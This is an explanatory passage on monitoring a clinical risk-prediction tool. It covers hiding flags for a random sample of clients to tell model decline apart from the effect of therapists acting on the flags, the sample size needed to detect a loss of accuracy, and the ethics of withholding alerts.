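Hiding the flags for a random sample of clients shows whether the model has got worse or therapists are preventing the outcomes it predicts, because the tool can't influence what happens in that sample. If 60% of hidden flags still come true, the model is as good as it was, and a lower figure among the other clients suggests that the therapists' response is helping. If the figure for hidden flags falls too, the model has got worse. Developers can also use the hidden sample to retrain the model without teaching it the effects of its own warnings.

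The sample of hidden flags has to be large enough to detect a loss of accuracy. The service in the silent-trial example takes on 3,000 clients a year. Hiding the flags for one client in ten would give it about 110 hidden flags a year, enough to measure the share that prove correct to within about 9 percentage points. That would reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a gradual decline, so a service of this size might hide the flags for more clients in the first year or pool its figures with those of other services that use the same software.

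Withholding warnings is easy to justify while nobody knows whether they help. It is harder once a trial has shown that they do, and withholding an urgent alert that saves lives would be wrong. A hospital that can't justify withholding alerts can have clinicians review a sample of them and judge whether each was reasonable given the record at the time. Their judgment doesn't depend on how the patient did afterwards, so a good alert isn't counted as a mistake when treatment succeeds.
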